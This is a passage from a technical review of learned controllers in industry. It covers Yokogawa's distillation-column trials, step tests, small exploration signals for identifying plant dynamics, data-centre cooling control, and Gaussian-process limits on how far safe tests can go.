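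Bloor and colleagues describe a controller that learned temperature control for an industrial *dividing-wall column* from records of past operation, then continued to learn on the column itself. Such a column has a vertical wall inside, which lets it separate several products in one vessel. The controller used Cal-QL, a variant of Conservative Q-Learning that keeps the learned values from falling below those of a reference policy, such as the old controller. If the learned values are too low, the first new data can make mediocre actions look excellent by comparison, and the controller may lose what it learned from the records. Bloor and colleagues call the project a success, but the controller's final performance can't be credited to the records alone, because it continued to learn on the column.

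The Siemens gas turbine studies in earlier sections all used simulated turbines, so they offer no evidence about first runs. Only Hein's wind farm test involved real turbines.

### Yokogawa's column controller

The Japanese automation company Yokogawa has taken reinforcement learning further into commercial use, though the evidence comes mostly from the company and its customers. Yokogawa (2022) and the chemical company JSR announced that a learned controller had run a chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. It did a job that existing automatic controllers could not handle and that staff had previously done by operating valves by hand. A year later, Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, had officially adopted the controller.

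Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* explains that the engineers first built a model of the plant on a simulator, where the controller's algorithm learned by trial and error. The 35-day run is therefore evidence that a controller trained on a good simulator can operate a distillation column, but not that a network fitted to old records could have replaced the simulator.

PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes a newer version in which software builds the simulator from two years of process history, and the controller learns on it before running at the site. Yokogawa also lists the commissioning of several learned controllers at an Aramco gas facility in October 2025. In a Japanese press release in November 2026, Yokogawa (2026) announced that its CENTUM control system would include AI functions as standard from version R7.02, on sale from 19 November.

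Yokogawa's claims go further than the trial supports. The 2022 announcement concludes that the test confirmed reinforcement learning can be safely applied in a real plant. Even if nothing went wrong in those 840 hours, the result would still be compatible with an average of one failure every 12 days. Yokogawa also defines its "autonomous control AI" as able to handle, to a certain extent, situations it has not encountered before. A controller trained on a physical simulator may well have encountered situations there that are missing from the plant's records, but the claim would need separate evidence for a controller trained on a model learned from those records.

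### Step tests and small signals

Process engineers have long accepted limited exploration on running plants. In a *step test*, they move one input by a fixed amount Δ, hold it there and record the response. Many processes roughly follow

y(t) = y₀ + KΔ(1 − e^(−(t − θ)/τ))

once a delay θ has passed. Here K is the gain, the final effect of one unit of input, and τ is the time it takes to complete 63% of the change. Suppose engineers open a steam valve by 2 percentage points. Nothing happens for 4 minutes, the temperature has risen by 1.9 °C after 14 minutes, and it finally settles 3 °C higher. Then θ is 4 minutes, τ is 10 minutes and K is 1.5 °C per percentage point.

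A step has to be large enough to stand out from the noise. A small random signal can be much gentler, because its effect is averaged over many repetitions and the normal controller can keep running. Plant A from the earlier example shows how much it adds. Its temperature follows x′ = 0.9x + 0.5u, and the old controller applies u = −0.8x. With a test signal d added to the action and random disturbances e, the records follow

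x′ = 0.5x + 0.5d + e.

The second 0.5 is b, the effect that the ordinary records could not reveal. After N steps, the standard error of its estimate is approximately

(standard deviation of e) / (standard deviation of d × √N).

Suppose e has a standard deviation of 1 °C, d has a standard deviation of 0.2, and each step lasts a minute. After 400 steps, or just under seven hours, the standard error of the estimate of b is 0.25. This is already small enough to make plant B, which has the same ordinary records but a b of 1.0, fairly unlikely. After 42 hours the standard error is 0.1, and the two plants are clearly different. The test signal increases the typical temperature deviation by only about 0.5%. Halving the signal would quadruple the time needed.

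### Exploration in working cooling systems

Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, used this kind of data to control cooling in a large commercial data centre. They started with little or no knowledge of its behaviour and made random changes to the controls within safe limits. After a few hours, they had enough data to fit a linear model without historical records. The controller then used this model to plan at every step, as PSO-P does.

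Jadhav and Liu give the result as a 17.9% reduction in cost. University of Waterloo lecture slides on the paper, *Data center cooling using model predictive control*, add that the controller was cheaper to run than both local PID controllers and controllers built on data collected without exploration. The second comparison matters more here because it suggests that the random changes themselves were valuable.

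Luo and colleagues kept exploring throughout their trials. Their model was an ensemble of ten networks, which predicted the energy use and the risk of breaking a limit for each possible action. In 95% of steps, the controller chose the permitted action with the lowest value of

predicted energy use + standard deviation of the ten predictions.

In the other 5%, about 14 times a day, it subtracted the standard deviation instead and picked an action at random, favouring those with low scores. This made actions with uncertain effects less attractive in normal operation and more attractive when the aim was to learn. Even exploratory actions had to stay within 59 limits on the settings and were not supposed to break any of 24 limits on the readings.

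Luo and colleagues had about ten times as much data from the rule-based controller as from their own, but in the end they trained only on their own. When they included the rule-based controller's data, the model could not learn how the number of running condenser pumps affected total energy use, although these pumps use a lot of power. They suspect that the fixed rules had tied the number of pumps too closely to other conditions. They could not run a separate trial to measure how much leaving out this data improved control.

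Gaussian processes can also decide how far each test should go. Suppose a room must stay below 25 °C, and engineers want to know how slowly its fans can run. The current speed is 80%, and the Gaussian process predicts these temperatures:

| Fan speed | Predicted temperature | Uncertainty (σ) | Prediction + 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 22.6 °C | 0.3 °C | 23.5 °C |
| 70% | 23.2 °C | 0.7 °C | 25.3 °C |
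| 60% | 24.4 °C | 1.8 °C | 29.8 °C |

All three predictions are below the limit, but only the one for 75% stays below it after adding three standard deviations, so the engineers try 75% first. If the result matches the prediction, σ at 70% might fall to 0.4 °C, which would lower the cautious estimate to 24.4 °C and allow the next test. Chan and colleagues point to related methods in plant optimisation, where a Gaussian process learns the difference between a plant and its model. Some also use a *trust region*, a limit on the distance from the current operating point, which typically grows when predictions are accurate and shrinks when they aren't.

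The safety of such tests depends on the plant responding as smoothly as assumed. If a fan stalls below 72%, measurements at 80% and 75% may give no sign of it. The method also has to wait for the temperature to settle before each new test, or it will record a slow response as a small one.

### When a few hours are worth more than years

Years of routine records can show how demand follows the weather, how equipment ages and which disturbances are common. A few hours of testing can show the effect of each action, but only near the settings tried and in that day's conditions. For example, a test on a mild morning will not show how a cooling system behaves at full load in August. It makes sense to use both, and to repeat the tests when load, season or equipment changes.

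Cooling systems were good places to try this because temperatures usually change over minutes, sensors detect the change, and the old controller can reverse it. A poor action within the permitted range mostly wastes some electricity. Engineers had agreed on the limits with the people who ran the buildings. Luo and colleagues found this difficult because the facility managers had never had to write down all their constraints before. Some limits conflicted so badly that they ruled out every action.

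Lademann and colleagues think that learning during operation could also work on their research factory's heating network, if the method explores safely and needs little data. They expect additional technical, organisational and economic obstacles in ordinary production.

The same approach would be much harder to justify on other plants. If a column takes 12 hours to settle, a test of a few hours would end before the column had finished responding to a single step change. Where dangers are delayed, as in BurnSim and the Industrial Benchmark, a test could stay within every visible limit and still cause damage later.
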